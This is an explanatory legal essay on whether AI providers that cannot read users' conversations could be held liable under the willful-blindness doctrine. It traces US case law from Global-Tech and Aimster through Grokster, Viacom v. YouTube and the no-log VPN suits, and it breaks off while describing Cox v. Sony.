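# Can an AI provider that cannot read its users' content be held liable for willful blindness?

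## What the question is and which legal ideas it needs

US courts call a person willfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Courts often treat such a person as if they knew the fact. The doctrine developed in criminal cases. It now matters to AI companies because some offer chatbots built so that the company's own staff cannot read what users write.

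A fraud ring might use a chatbot of this kind to write a letter in the style of a bank's security department and translate it into four languages. The ring then sends the letter to several thousand pensioners, some of whom lose their savings. The provider supplied the tool and perhaps collected a monthly fee, but nobody at the company saw the letters. The victims cannot find the ring, so they sue the provider. The question is whether the company can defend itself by saying it did not know, or whether it counts against the company that it set up its service so that it would not know.

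The answer depends partly on which kind of claim the victims bring, because only some claims require proof of what the provider knew. It also depends on how the provider came to be unable to read its users' content.

### Four ways of not seeing

Many companies could read their users' chats but do not. In *How to Think About the Privacy of Cloud-Based AI*, Andrew Ng calls this "limited access", meaning that employees do not look at the data unless a court order compels them to or a safety filter flags something.

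Other providers delete prompts and answers once the model has processed the request, a commitment known as zero data retention (ZDR). Their machines briefly hold readable text, which the provider cannot read after it is deleted.

In an unreadable service, encryption or hardware prevents the provider from reading users' content. The hardware is usually a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a server whose contents the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read.

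Finally, the user may run the model on their own machine, in which case the chats never reach the developer at all.

An operator still has some information about its users when their content is encrypted. Ng points out that the company behind an encrypted messenger such as Signal or WhatsApp may see who writes to whom, when, and how large the messages are. An AI provider will often have account and payment details as well, and it can receive complaints from outside.

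### Direct and secondary liability

Direct liability is liability for one's own wrong, while secondary liability is for a wrong that someone else directly commits. The ring committed the fraud, so the claim against the provider is mainly secondary. Although the provider's own model wrote the letters, fraud requires an intention to deceive, and nobody at the company had one. The case for direct liability is stronger where the wrong needs no guilty mind. Direct copyright infringement is such a wrong, as the law professor Tyler Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026). If a court decided that the provider itself had copied a song when its model printed the lyrics, the provider could not defend itself by showing that no employee saw them.

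Contributory liability is secondary liability for helping or encouraging the wrong. For half a century, the federal appeals courts used a formula from a 1971 copyright case, *Gershwin v. Columbia Artists*, which made a person liable if they knew of the infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it. Under that formula, a provider's liability could depend heavily on what it knew. In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the rule for copyright in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al*. The provider of a service is now contributorily liable only if it intended people to infringe with it. A plaintiff can show that intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or sold a tailored service, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use, which hardly describes a general-purpose chatbot.

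Inducement means actively encouraging others to commit the wrong. An early example is *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911). A film company made an unlicensed film of the novel *Ben Hur* and sold it to dealers, who supplied it for public showing. The company didn't show the film itself, but it had advertised the film for that use, and the Supreme Court held it liable. A provider that marketed its chatbot to scammers would be in the same position. Advertising privacy would not put a provider in that position unless the provider also suggested that the privacy was for hiding wrongdoing.

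Vicarious liability does not require knowledge. It requires the power to control the wrongdoer and, in copyright, a direct financial benefit. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), Justice John Paul Stevens describes a company with 23 chain stores that let an outside firm run its record departments in return for 10 or 12 percent of the revenue. The firm sold bootlegs, and the company was liable because it could have policed the sales and it earned money from them. Landlords who collected a fixed rent and took no part in what their tenants did were not liable. A provider therefore cannot defeat this kind of claim just by showing that it did not know what its users were doing. It might still argue that it cannot control what it cannot read, but Ochoa reports that most courts find enough control in the power to cut off a user's access, and a provider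 that cannot read content can normally still close an account.

The fraud victims would most likely plead aiding and abetting, which applies well beyond copyright. In civil law, this means knowingly giving substantial help to another's wrong, while criminal law requires helping with intent that the crime succeed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, concurring in *Cox*, read the Court's recent civil decisions as requiring intent as well, but added that courts can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. In her example, a person gives someone a gun, knowing with certainty that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. A court could find that this person intentionally aided the shooting, even if they did not want anyone shot.

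Failing to stop others from breaking the law does not by itself make a company their accomplice. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) opens with Justice Elena Kagan's statement that a manufacturer is not the accomplice of every independent retailer it fails to make obey the law.

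### Products that some people misuse

Nearly every provider knows that some customers will misuse what it sells. The Supreme Court dealt with that kind of knowledge in *Sony v. Universal*. Two film studios had sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because owners were taping copyrighted programs. Sony had constructive knowledge of this, meaning that it should have known, whether or not it actually did, and its only contact with buyers was at the sale. The Court held, five to four, that a seller is not liable merely because buyers also misuse a product capable of substantial lawful uses. It found that the main use of the Betamax, recording a program to watch once at a later time, was lawful.

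Ochoa objects to extending this reasoning from products to services. Sony could not tell which buyers would infringe, whereas a service provider keeps dealing with its users and may learn which of them are breaking the law. On that view, a model that people download is rather like a Betamax, but a chatbot running on the provider's own servers is much less like one.

### Claims that do not depend on knowing about the user

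In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. In a product liability case over design, it asks whether the defendant sold a defectively designed product. Neither claim requires the victims to show that the provider knew about this particular ring. Their lawyer would argue that fraud was a foreseeable use of the chatbot and that a careful company would have kept some means of spotting it. The court would then be judging the company's decision not to look, which had protected it against a charge of knowledge. But the victims must persuade the court that the company owed a duty to strangers whom its customers cheated, which US courts are often slow to accept, and a product claim also requires that the chatbot count as a product.

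Two federal statutes can end some of these cases early. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars most claims that treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, though it does not block federal prosecutions or intellectual property claims. The copyright safe harbor in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects online services from liability for certain infringements by their users if the services meet conditions such as having a policy of terminating repeat infringers.

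Section 230 fits the ring's own words better than letters that the provider's model composed. Ochoa explains that a service can qualify for the safe harbor without monitoring its users or searching for signs of infringement.

### The ladder of mental states

Where a claim does depend on the defendant's state of mind, lawyers use a rough scale of culpability. Most of its levels come from the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute drafted for legislatures. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists the Code's four mental states from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The Code does not make willful blindness a level of its own but covers it through a separate rule, under which a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless that person actually believes that it does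 not exist.

| Mental state | Meaning | The provider and the fraud ring |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the result | The company wants the fraud to succeed |
| Actual knowledge | Being aware of the fact, or practically certain of the result | A bank has shown the company the letters and the account they came from, and the company believes the bank |
| Willful blindness | Believing the fact highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it | The company strongly suspects the account and orders staff not to open the bank's report |
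| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The company foresees a serious fraud problem and launches with no safeguards |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk one should have noticed | The company never thought about fraud |

Proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. Negligence under the Model Penal Code is a criminal standard that requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. A smaller deviation is enough for an ordinary civil negligence claim.

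### The test in *Global-Tech*

The current law distinguishing willful blindness from recklessness comes from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers (text published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property). SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it was free to sell the design, but did not tell the lawyer that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent. Pentalpha sold the fryers to Sunbeam, an American company, and SEB eventually sued Pentalpha for inducing infringement, a claim that requires knowledge of the patent.

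The appeals court had found it enough that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk that a patent existed. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too loose and set out two requirements:

1. The defendant actually believed, and not merely should have believed, that the fact was very likely true.
2. The defendant took deliberate steps to avoid learning whether it was.

Pentalpha still lost, because its president, John Sham, held many US patents and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually lack US markings. The Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to claim plausible deniability later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, this was the first time the Supreme Court had held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and the holding could extend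 to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

Recklessness meets neither part of the test for willful blindness. Suppose a provider can read its users' chats but seldom does. Before launch, its analysts estimate that one account in 200 will belong to a fraudster, and the managers go ahead without safeguards. A jury might well call that reckless. But the managers do not believe it highly probable that any particular account is fraudulent, since as far as they know the chance is half a percent. And although they have not tried to find out which accounts are fraudulent, they have done nothing to avoid finding out.

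An unreadable service changes the second part of that analysis, because the provider took a deliberate step when it built the service so that nobody could read users' content. It is much less clear that the provider did so *to avoid learning* of a crime. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*, thought that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that how blameworthy it is may depend on a person's reasons for staying blind. He gave the example of a defense lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the stand. The majority's test does not mention good reasons, but the majority relied heavily on the lack of any innocent explanation for what Sham did. A company that encrypts its customers' conversations can offer an obvious innocent explanation, which is that encryption protects their privacy.

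The first part of the test then depends on which fact the provider is accused of avoiding. Any large provider already knows that some user among millions is committing fraud, but under *Sony* such general knowledge does not make a seller liable for copyright infringement. A provider that cannot read its users' content will usually have no reason to think that a particular account probably belongs to a fraud ring until somebody complains. A federal appeals court faced this problem in 2003 in the case of Aimster, a file-swapping service that encrypted its users' traffic so that the company itself could not read it.

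## Aimster: a file-swapping service that encrypted traffic against itself

Aimster let people swap files, mostly popular songs, over the internet. Its founder, John Deep, had it running by August 2000, and it reached an estimated two to three million users. Record companies and music publishers sued in 2001. The following year, in *In Re: Aimster Copyright Litigation*, Judge Marvin Aspen granted them a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a trial settles the case, and the injunction put Aimster out of business.

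Deep appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, arguing that he could not have known what users were copying because his software encrypted everything they sent one another. Judge Richard Posner (2003), writing for a three-judge panel in *In re: Aimster Copyright Litigation*, rejected that argument and upheld the injunction.

### How the service worked

Aimster ran on top of the instant-messaging service of AOL, then a large internet provider. Swapping a song took four steps:

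1. The user downloaded Aimster's free software and registered with a password and a user name, which did not have to be a real name.
2. The user picked a folder of files to share and could name other users as "buddies". For a user who named nobody, every Aimster user counted as a buddy.
3. To find a song, the user typed in its title. Aimster's server searched the shared folders of everyone online and listed the matches.
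4. The user chose a match, and the server told the computer holding the file to send it. The sender's copy of the software encrypted the file and the recipient's copy decrypted it.

The songs were stored on users' own computers, not on Aimster's server, so Posner did not treat Aimster as a direct infringer. He compared it to a stock exchange, which matches buyers with sellers but does not hold the shares.

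The encryption hid less than Deep claimed. He swore that his company had no idea when users exchanged files, who they were or what they exchanged. Aspen accepted that the company might not know about particular transfers. But a search on the system showed which screen names were offering which songs, and all of those users had to log in. The record companies' trade association also sent the company three warning letters in 2001, the second of which included screen shots of about 2,900 recordings on offer.

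A tutorial on Aimster's website showed users how to share files. All of its examples were copyrighted songs, including some that the industry had already complained about. Deep said that an outsider had written the tutorial and that he had not known what was in it, which Aspen found "simply unbelievable".

Aimster also ran Club Aimster, which charged members $4.95 a month. Members saw a list of the 40 songs that users were downloading most, with short reviews and a "Play" button beside each one. Clicking the button found a copy on another user's computer and started the transfer. The songs were always under copyright. Posner refused to treat the club as separate from the free software because, he said, the club's fees were Aimster's only source of funding.

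### Why knowledge was not enough

The record companies argued that *Sony*, the Betamax case, protected only sellers of products. A service provider, they said, should be liable whenever it knows that people are using its service to infringe copyright, because it can monitor those people and cut them off.

Posner agreed that a service's ability to stop infringement is relevant to liability, but he disagreed with the recording industry that it is decisive. He used AOL's messaging service as a counterexample, since some of the files its subscribers sent each other were undoubtedly copyrighted. If finding and stopping those transfers were very burdensome, the industry's rule would expose AOL to an injunction and to damages it could not estimate. AOL might have to close the service or let the copyright owners take it over. Posner found the industry's position paradoxical because some of the record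 companies suing Aimster belonged to AOL's parent company.

Sony had known about infringement too. The majority in that case acknowledged that a quarter of Betamax users fast-forwarded through commercials, which Posner regarded as infringing, yet Sony still won. He therefore thought another appeals court was wrong to suggest, in its 2001 decision on the file-swapping service Napster, that actual knowledge of specific infringing uses is enough to make a provider liable.

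This part of the ruling favors providers that can see what their users do. If knowing about some infringement does not by itself create liability, a provider with mostly lawful users has less reason to blind itself.

### Why encryption did not defeat knowledge

Deep also relied on *Sony*. The Supreme Court had refused to hold Sony liable based on constructive knowledge, and Deep said he had nothing more than that, because the encryption kept him from learning which songs people were copying.

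Posner answered that willful blindness is knowledge, in copyright as in the rest of the law. A person who strongly suspects that he is involved in shady dealings, and who takes steps to avoid learning exactly what they are, has a guilty state of mind. Posner cited *United States v. Diaz*, a 1988 drug case in which a trafficker wanted to be able to deny knowing about the deliveries, so he sometimes stayed away from them and sometimes pretended to be busy under the hood of his car. The trafficker did not escape liability, and in Posner's view Deep could not escape it by using encryption.

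Deep must have suspected, in Posner's words, that "maybe all the users of his service" were copyright infringers. This explains why the usual distinction between general and specific knowledge did not help him. Anyone who knows that almost everybody on a service is breaking the law also knows that any particular user probably is. The provider in the earlier example expects one account in 200 to belong to a fraudster, so it has no reason to believe that any particular account probably does.

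"Strongly suspecting" is a looser standard than the one the Supreme Court later set in *Global-Tech*, which requires a belief that the fact is highly probable. Deep would probably have met the stricter standard too, given the letters, the tutorial and the song chart. It is less certain that he adopted encryption to avoid knowing. Posner cited no memo or testimony showing that motive. He concluded that Aimster had blinded itself in the hope of coming within the *Sony* rule, mainly because Aimster had offered no evidence of another benefit.

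Aspen had reached the same result without relying on willful blindness. He found that Deep actually knew about the infringement from the letters, the tutorial, the chat rooms and the club. He wrote that no precedent required knowledge of specific transfers between specific users. He added that constructive knowledge would be enough, and that it was disingenuous for the company to plead ignorance when that ignorance was due entirely to its own encryption. His reasoning would have supported the same result even if Deep had had an excellent reason to encrypt.

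### The dress seller and the massage parlor

Aimster also argued that it was not liable because people could use its system lawfully, whether or not they did. Posner rejected this with a comparison from the criminal law of aiding and abetting. A shopkeeper who sells slinky dresses does not aid and abet prostitution, even if he knows which of his customers are prostitutes. He contributes very little to prostitution, and the threat of prosecuting such shopkeepers would do more harm than good. But a massage parlor owner who knows that his employees sell only sex is an aider and abettor, even if they are capable of giving massages.

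Sony resembled the dress seller. To decide whether Aimster did too, Posner looked at how it had presented itself and how people used it. Aimster's tutorial was the invitation to infringe that the Supreme Court had found missing in *Sony*, and Club Aimster let users infringe with one click.

This evidence did not rule out substantial lawful use. But Posner thought it strong enough to shift the burden of production to Aimster, meaning that Aimster now had to bring forward some evidence of lawful use or lose the point. He even suggested what it might have shown. New bands might let people copy their songs for free in order to find an audience. A traveler might download a CD that he owned but had left at home. Friends who met through the service might want the encryption for dirty jokes or off-color photographs. (Aimster's lawyer had in fact told Aspen that many of the files were adult photographs.)

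Posner wanted to know how probable these possibilities were. Aimster's only evidence that anyone had ever used the service lawfully was Deep's unsupported declaration. Posner also answered the complaint that Aspen had held no evidentiary hearing. He said Aimster had made its own search for evidence harder by encrypting, and called this a "self-inflicted wound".

That is a little harsh, because a service can have good reasons to hide its users' files from itself, and it may then struggle to prove that the files are lawful. But a provider can gather other evidence by asking its customers what they use the service for, without reading anything they send. As Aspen pointed out, Aimster had not produced any real user who swapped lawful files, or any business that used the service to exchange records, though Deep had said businesses might do so.

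### The disproportionate-cost test

Posner added that when a file-sharing service has both lawful uses and substantial infringing ones, the provider can avoid contributory liability only by showing that it would have been "disproportionately costly" to eliminate the infringing uses or at least reduce them substantially.

Aimster also failed this test because it had not shown that encryption "effective against the service provider itself" made the service much better or much cheaper to run. Encryption can protect a message from hackers and other outsiders while the company keeps a key, so Aimster needed to show that its users gained something from shutting out Aimster too.

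To see how the test might work, suppose that ending the encryption would prevent $1 million in infringement a year. If the change would cost the provider $50,000 and customers would hardly care, the provider should make it. If it would drive away lawful customers worth $20 million, the provider may keep the encryption. Posner did not say how far the cost must exceed the benefit to be disproportionate, or how a court should value privacy.

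Critics objected to this vagueness. *What's New?* (2003), posted on a Harvard-hosted blog two days after the ruling, warned that the decision would leave people who build technology more uncertain than before. The law professors Lemley and Reese argued in *Reducing Digital Copyright Infringement Without Restricting Innovation* (2004) that an inventor would have to consider whether another design would reduce infringement, what it would cost, and whether a judge would later call that cost disproportionate. They also thought the test went beyond *Sony*. Sony could have built a recorder that made infringement harder, and the dissenting justices discussed such designs, but the majority did not treat them as relevant.

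In a student note in a Berkeley law journal, *In re Aimster & MGM, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, Elizabeth Miles (2004) objected to the burden of production because she read *Sony* as suggesting that the copyright owner must show a lack of lawful uses. Estimating the uses of a new technology is also hard. Posner observed that people came to use video recorders mainly to watch films they had bought or rented, a use the industry had not been sure of in 1984. A court that required evidence of actual use at that time would have missed the most valuable use.

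The computer scientist Ed Felten questioned the ruling on technical grounds in Princeton CITP's *Aimster Loses*. If users want to send each other sensitive but lawful material, it makes sense to encrypt it from sender to recipient. Having a server in the middle decrypt and re-encrypt each file takes extra computing, and anyone who breaks into the server may be able to read the files. Felten allowed that Deep may have wanted to stay ignorant, but he noted that Aimster had apparently never presented these engineering arguments to the court, although they were the kind of evidence that Posner found missing.

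Ten economists and law professors, including Kenneth Arrow, Ian Ayres and Gary Becker, gave the best defense of a cost-based test in *Brief of Amici Curiae Kenneth J. Arrow*, which supported the film studios in a later Supreme Court case about the file-sharing company Grokster. The brief did not cite *Aimster*, but it addressed the same problem. They argued that if a company is completely immune once its product has enough lawful uses, it has no incentive to discourage the unlawful ones, even when it could do so cheaply and without bothering anybody else. They compared such companies to employers, whom the law holds liable for harm their employees do at work partly because employers are well placed to prevent it.

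Arrow and colleagues thought courts should weigh the loss of privacy when deciding how much a company must do to prevent misuse. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by watching calling patterns more closely, but they thought it should not be liable for failing to, since the monitoring would raise serious privacy concerns and might interfere with legitimate calls. They also wanted courts to compare a product's lawful uses with the next-best lawful way of doing the same thing. Swapping copies of the Bible is lawful, for example, but it adds little when dozens of websites already give the text away.

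Posner defended the idea in a July 2005 blog post. *Posner Opines on Grokster* (sesomedia, 2005) quotes his fear that the argument from unexpected future benefits would abolish contributory liability, because nobody can rule out that a product will turn out to have such benefits. He proposed a "middle way", which Freedom to Tinker also reported, that would protect companies that take all reasonable, cost-justified measures against infringement.

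The economists have the stronger argument about incentives, because total immunity rewards a company for ignoring cheap precautions. But the critics are right that Posner's version puts the provider in a difficult position, because it must prove the value of privacy, which is hard to measure, to a court that may already regard the encryption as suspicious. Requiring the plaintiff to identify a cheap precaution first would keep most of the incentive and remove much of the uncertainty.

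### Is a provider that cannot look willfully blind?

Posner limited what he said about willful blindness in *Aimster*, but people often summarize the case as holding that a provider's inability to monitor its users is willful blindness. This shorthand was in use by the day after the decision, when a developers' mailing list circulated a news story under the subject line *court rules "willful blindness is knowledge"* (2003). Davis Wright Tremaine's *7th Circuit Affirms Preliminary Injunction Shutting Down Aimster* (2003) was more careful, repeating the phrase about willful blindness but also quoting the beginning of the sentence in which Posner limited it.

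In that passage, Posner wrote that a company offering encrypted messaging or encryption software is not automatically a contributory infringer when its customers use it to infringe. Encryption protects privacy, which he called a social benefit that also has social costs. His point was only that encryption does not immunize a provider "that would otherwise be a contributory infringer".

One way to apply that sentence is to imagine the same service without encryption, so that its owner can see every transfer. If he would be liable, encrypting the traffic does not save him. If he would not be liable, because most of the use is lawful and he does nothing to encourage the rest, the encryption has not hidden anything that would have made him liable. Encryption therefore makes no difference on the question of knowledge, but it hurt Aimster in other ways, because it left the company short of evidence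 and counted against it under the cost test.

The table compares the four conditions present in Aimster's case with those of AOL's messaging service, for which AOL was testing encryption at the time.

| Condition | Aimster | AOL's messaging service |
|---|---|---|
| Strong suspicion | Deep must have suspected that most or all users were infringing | Some users were certainly sending copyrighted files |
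| Invitation to infringe | The tutorial and Club Aimster | None, according to Aspen |
| No shown lawful use | No evidence of any | Ordinary conversation and business messages |
| Blinding step without proven value | No evidence that users gained from shutting out Aimster | Some industries and federal agencies reportedly saw encryption as critical to adopting instant messaging |

Posner did not present these conditions as a formal test or say what would happen if one were missing. Under his cost test, he might have held a provider liable even if it had real lawful users and had never invited anyone to infringe. Miles classed Posner's new version of the *Sony* rule as dicta, meaning remarks that are unnecessary to a decision and do not bind later courts. That is slightly too strong, because Posner also said that Aimster failed the cost test. But he had already found that the industry was likely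 to win, since Aimster had shown no lawful use. The safest reading is that *Aimster* decides the case of a provider that meets all four conditions. The invitation to infringe would matter most in a copyright case today, because *Cox* now requires proof of inducement or of a tailored service.

An ordinary chatbot with encrypted conversations would look much more like AOL's service than Aimster. People use it for many lawful purposes, and its provider normally has no reason to suspect most users. The provider would still be wise to keep evidence of why its customers want privacy from the company itself.

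### What the court did not decide

The appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, issued before any final judgment on the copyright claims, so Posner had to decide only whether the industry was likely to win at trial and whether the balance of harm favored stopping Aimster in the meantime. He thought the balance favored stopping Aimster, because nobody could reliably estimate the industry's losses and Aimster would probably be unable to pay for them. The industry had to post a $500,000 bond to cover Aimster's losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong.

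The factual record was also thin. Deep and his companies had filed for bankruptcy in March 2002, and the bankruptcy judge let the copyright case proceed only if Aspen held no further hearings apart from oral argument and conferences. Aspen said he would probably have decided without an evidentiary hearing anyway. No witness had explained in court why Aimster used encryption or what it was worth to users. A company with identical software that presented such evidence might have done better.

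The two judges differed on vicarious liability. Aspen thought the industry was likely to win on that claim too, because Aimster's terms of service allowed it to expel users, every user had to log in, and the company made money from people who came for the infringing songs. He did not think it mattered that the encryption might prevent Aimster from blocking individuals. Posner was less confident. He reasoned that Aimster could have dropped the encryption and monitored its users, but Sony could also have redesigned its recorder, and the Supreme Court had not held Sony vicariously liable. He left the question open and treated Aimster's "ostrich-like refusal" to look as further evidence of contributory infringement. *Aimster* therefore does not settle whether a provider "controls" its users if it has made itself unable to see their activity.

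Both judges refused Aimster the copyright safe harbor. To qualify, a service must carry out a policy of expelling repeat infringers. Aimster had posted such a policy but admitted it could not enforce the policy, because the encryption hid who was sending what. Aspen held that adopting a policy and then deliberately making it impossible to carry out does not count as implementing it. Posner agreed and stressed that Aimster had also invited people to infringe and taught them how.

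This seems to conflict with the rule that a service need not monitor its users to qualify for the safe harbor. The two rules are compatible if a service can act on complaints without reading anything. A copyright owner might identify an account that keeps offering its songs, and the provider could close that account while everyone else's messages stayed encrypted. Aimster said it could not tell which users had made which transfers. Posner did not rule on a service that encrypts content but can still act on such complaints, though he remarked that AOL's plan to offer encryption would complicate its claim to the safe harbor.

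In January 2004 the Supreme Court declined to hear Deep's appeal. The Seventh Circuit's ruling remained binding on federal trial courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but appeals courts elsewhere were free to disagree with it.

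## From Luvdarts to Cox: how copyright law moved away from knowledge

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. In 2004 it ruled for Grokster and StreamCast, two file-sharing companies that could see even less of their users' activity than Aimster could. The film studios and record companies appealed. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court based its decision on what the two companies intended and gave much less weight to what they knew. Lower courts kept using knowledge as a test for another two decades, until *Cox*.

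### *Grokster*: evidence of purpose

Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let users' computers search one another for files. Napster had kept a central index of its users' songs, and Ochoa describes the two companies as successors that tried to avoid Napster's fate by not keeping one. Grokster's software sent each search to users' computers that it had picked to hold temporary indexes, while StreamCast's program, Morpheus, passed each search from one computer to the next. Nothing went through a company server, so neither company knew when somebody copied a particular file. They won in the Ninth Circuit because the judges required actual knowledge of specific infringements.

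The companies knew in general terms that infringement was widespread. A statistician working for the studios found that nearly 90% of the files on offer on one network were copyrighted works. The studios notified the companies of 8 million such files. When users emailed for help playing films they had downloaded, the companies gave it.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice David Souter, in the opinion that WIPO reproduces, held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows. He found that object in three kinds of evidence:

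- **Customers.** Both companies went after Napster's former users, a known market for free music. StreamCast drafted an advertisement calling its software the "#1 alternative to Napster", and its chief technology officer said the goal was to get sued, because that was the best way to get into the news.
- **Filtering.** Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast turned down another company's offer to help monitor infringement, and it blocked the internet addresses of organizations that it believed were monitoring its network.
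- **Revenue.** Both companies sold advertising, which earned more as people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing.

Souter limited the second of these in a footnote. According to the headnote in a copy posted by SCOTUSblog (2009), a court cannot find contributory liability merely because a company failed to take steps against infringement. It needs other evidence of intent, at least where the product is capable of substantial lawful uses.

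Posner treated Aimster's encryption as equivalent to knowledge. Under *Grokster*, a refusal to look can help prove a bad purpose, but only alongside other evidence, such as advertising. The footnote is also hard to reconcile with Posner's cost test, under which a provider with real lawful users could be held liable simply for omitting a cheap precaution.

### Picture messages, YouTube and a bookmarking site

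Souter had left open whether contributory liability could rest on anything besides inducement and the *Sony* rule. The appeals courts therefore kept the older test of knowledge plus material contribution, and still had to decide when a provider that did not look for infringement should count as knowing about it.

Luvdarts sold multimedia greeting cards for mobile phones. Each came with a notice that people could share it only once, which buyers ignored. Luvdarts sued AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile, whose networks carried the messages, and lost in the Ninth Circuit. It had sent the carriers 150-page lists of its titles and demanded "accountability". But Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain (2013) pointed out in *Luvdarts, LLC v. AT&T Mobility, LLC* that the lists did not show which titles people had infringed, who had done it or when. The carriers knew only that infringement was possible, but contributory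 liability required knowledge of specific infringements.

Luvdarts then argued that the carriers were willfully blind. O'Scannlain accepted that blindness to specific facts would count as knowledge, citing *Aimster*. He applied the two-part test from *Global-Tech*, which required Luvdarts to allege that the carriers believed infringement was likely occurring on their networks and took deliberate steps to avoid learning about it. Luvdarts had alleged neither. At most, the carriers had built and run their networks without caring about the risk.

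"Likely" is a lower standard than the "high probability" in *Global-Tech*, and nearly any large network would meet it, so the second part of the test matters more. The phone companies had never had a way to check picture messages for copyright, so they had not removed one. A chatbot provider that encrypts its users' conversations has taken a deliberate step, so *Luvdarts* protects it less securely, though it could still argue that it took the step to protect privacy.

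YouTube could view the videos its users uploaded, and sometimes did. Viacom and other owners sued it over about 79,000 clips that appeared on the site between 2005 and 2008. YouTube relied on the copyright safe harbor for hosts of users' material. A host loses this protection if it knows of infringing material, or of facts that make the infringement apparent, and does not promptly remove it. In *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), Judge José Cabranes wrote for the Second Circuit in New York that the host must know of specific infringing items, because it can promptly remove something only if it knows what to remove.

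Cabranes applied that requirement strictly. Google's financial adviser had allegedly estimated that more than 60% of YouTube's content was "premium" copyrighted material and that the owners had authorized only 10% of it. If so, more than half of the site's content was unauthorized, and a clip picked at random was probably infringing. Posner had reasoned the same way about Aimster's users. Cabranes held that such estimates were not enough on their own to send the case to a jury. He gave more weight to emails about particular clips, including one in which a founder of YouTube wanted to keep a CNN clip of the space shuttle until the company was "bigger and better known".

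Cabranes also reconciled willful blindness with the rule that a service need not monitor its users to keep the safe harbor, holding that the rule limits the doctrine without abolishing it. A host does not have to look for infringement just because it knows generally that some is taking place. But if it is aware of a high probability that a specific item infringes and consciously avoids confirming this, a court can treat it as knowing. The Second Circuit sent the case back, and YouTube won again. According to the summary in Midpage's *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube* (2013), the trial court found neither knowledge of specific infringements nor willful blindness.

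The Second Circuit was stricter about the separate duty to expel repeat infringers. A jury had ruled against MP3tunes, an online music company that received takedown notices but did not track which users had created the infringing links or copied the files. *EMI v. MP3Tunes*, on Stanford's WILMap, quotes the court's view that this failure could show willful blindness to repeat infringement. Aimster had lost the safe harbor for much the same reason. A provider that keeps no record of which account did what may be unable to carry out the repeat-infringer policy on which its protection depends.

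Posner returned to the subject in 2012, in a case about myVidster, a site that let people bookmark videos hosted elsewhere and watch them in a frame surrounded by advertising. Flava Works, a producer of pornographic films, sent notices about its videos, and myVidster declined to remove the links. The trial judge called this "the epitome of willful blindness", as Mass Law Blog reports, and issued an injunction.

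In *Flava Works, Inc. v. Gunter*, Posner (2012) vacated the injunction. He accepted that myVidster knew some of the bookmarked videos were infringing, but he saw no evidence that it encouraged anyone to upload them. He also reasoned that a person who only watches a video does not copy it, and compared such a viewer to someone who sneaks into a movie theater, which is wrong but does not infringe copyright. Posner wrote that "a noninfringer doesn't need a safe harbor", so if myVidster was not contributing to infringement, it did not matter whether it had answered the notices properly.

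Posner distinguished *Aimster* in two ways. Aimster had encouraged people to swap songs, and it had produced no evidence that anyone ever used the service lawfully. Flava had identified only 300 bookmarks of its videos among the 1.2 million on myVidster. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, contrasted the two decisions, noting that Posner had allowed an injunction against Aimster even though its operators did not know of specific infringements. His 2012 reasoning did not rely on what he had said about willful blindness in 2003. He considered knowledge relevant only if the defendant was actually helping people to infringe.

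### VPN services that keep no logs

Starting in 2021, film companies filed a series of lawsuits against virtual private network (VPN) providers. A VPN relays customers' traffic through the provider's servers, and many providers promise to keep no logs. If a customer downloads a pirated film, the copyright owner can trace the download to the provider's server, but a provider that keeps no logs cannot tell which customer it was.

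In a Florida suit against LiquidVPN, the film companies relied heavily on advertising that promoted the service to users of Popcorn Time, a piracy app. The court entered a default judgment of about $14 million in 2022. TorGuard, another VPN, settled that year and agreed to block BitTorrent, a common file-sharing protocol, on its US servers. Neither case decided whether keeping no logs is willful blindness. In a default judgment the court takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, and TorGuard settled before any court ruled on the question. LiquidVPN's advertising would have been the stronger evidence, since it resembles what StreamCast did.

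### *Cox v. Sony*

All these courts assumed that a provider with enough specific knowledge of infringement could be liable if it kept helping. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that assumption in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects illegal file sharing and traces it to an internet (IP) address. In roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement. Cox could match an address to a subscriber's account but not to a person, since everyone in a household, coffee shop or dormitory may share one address.

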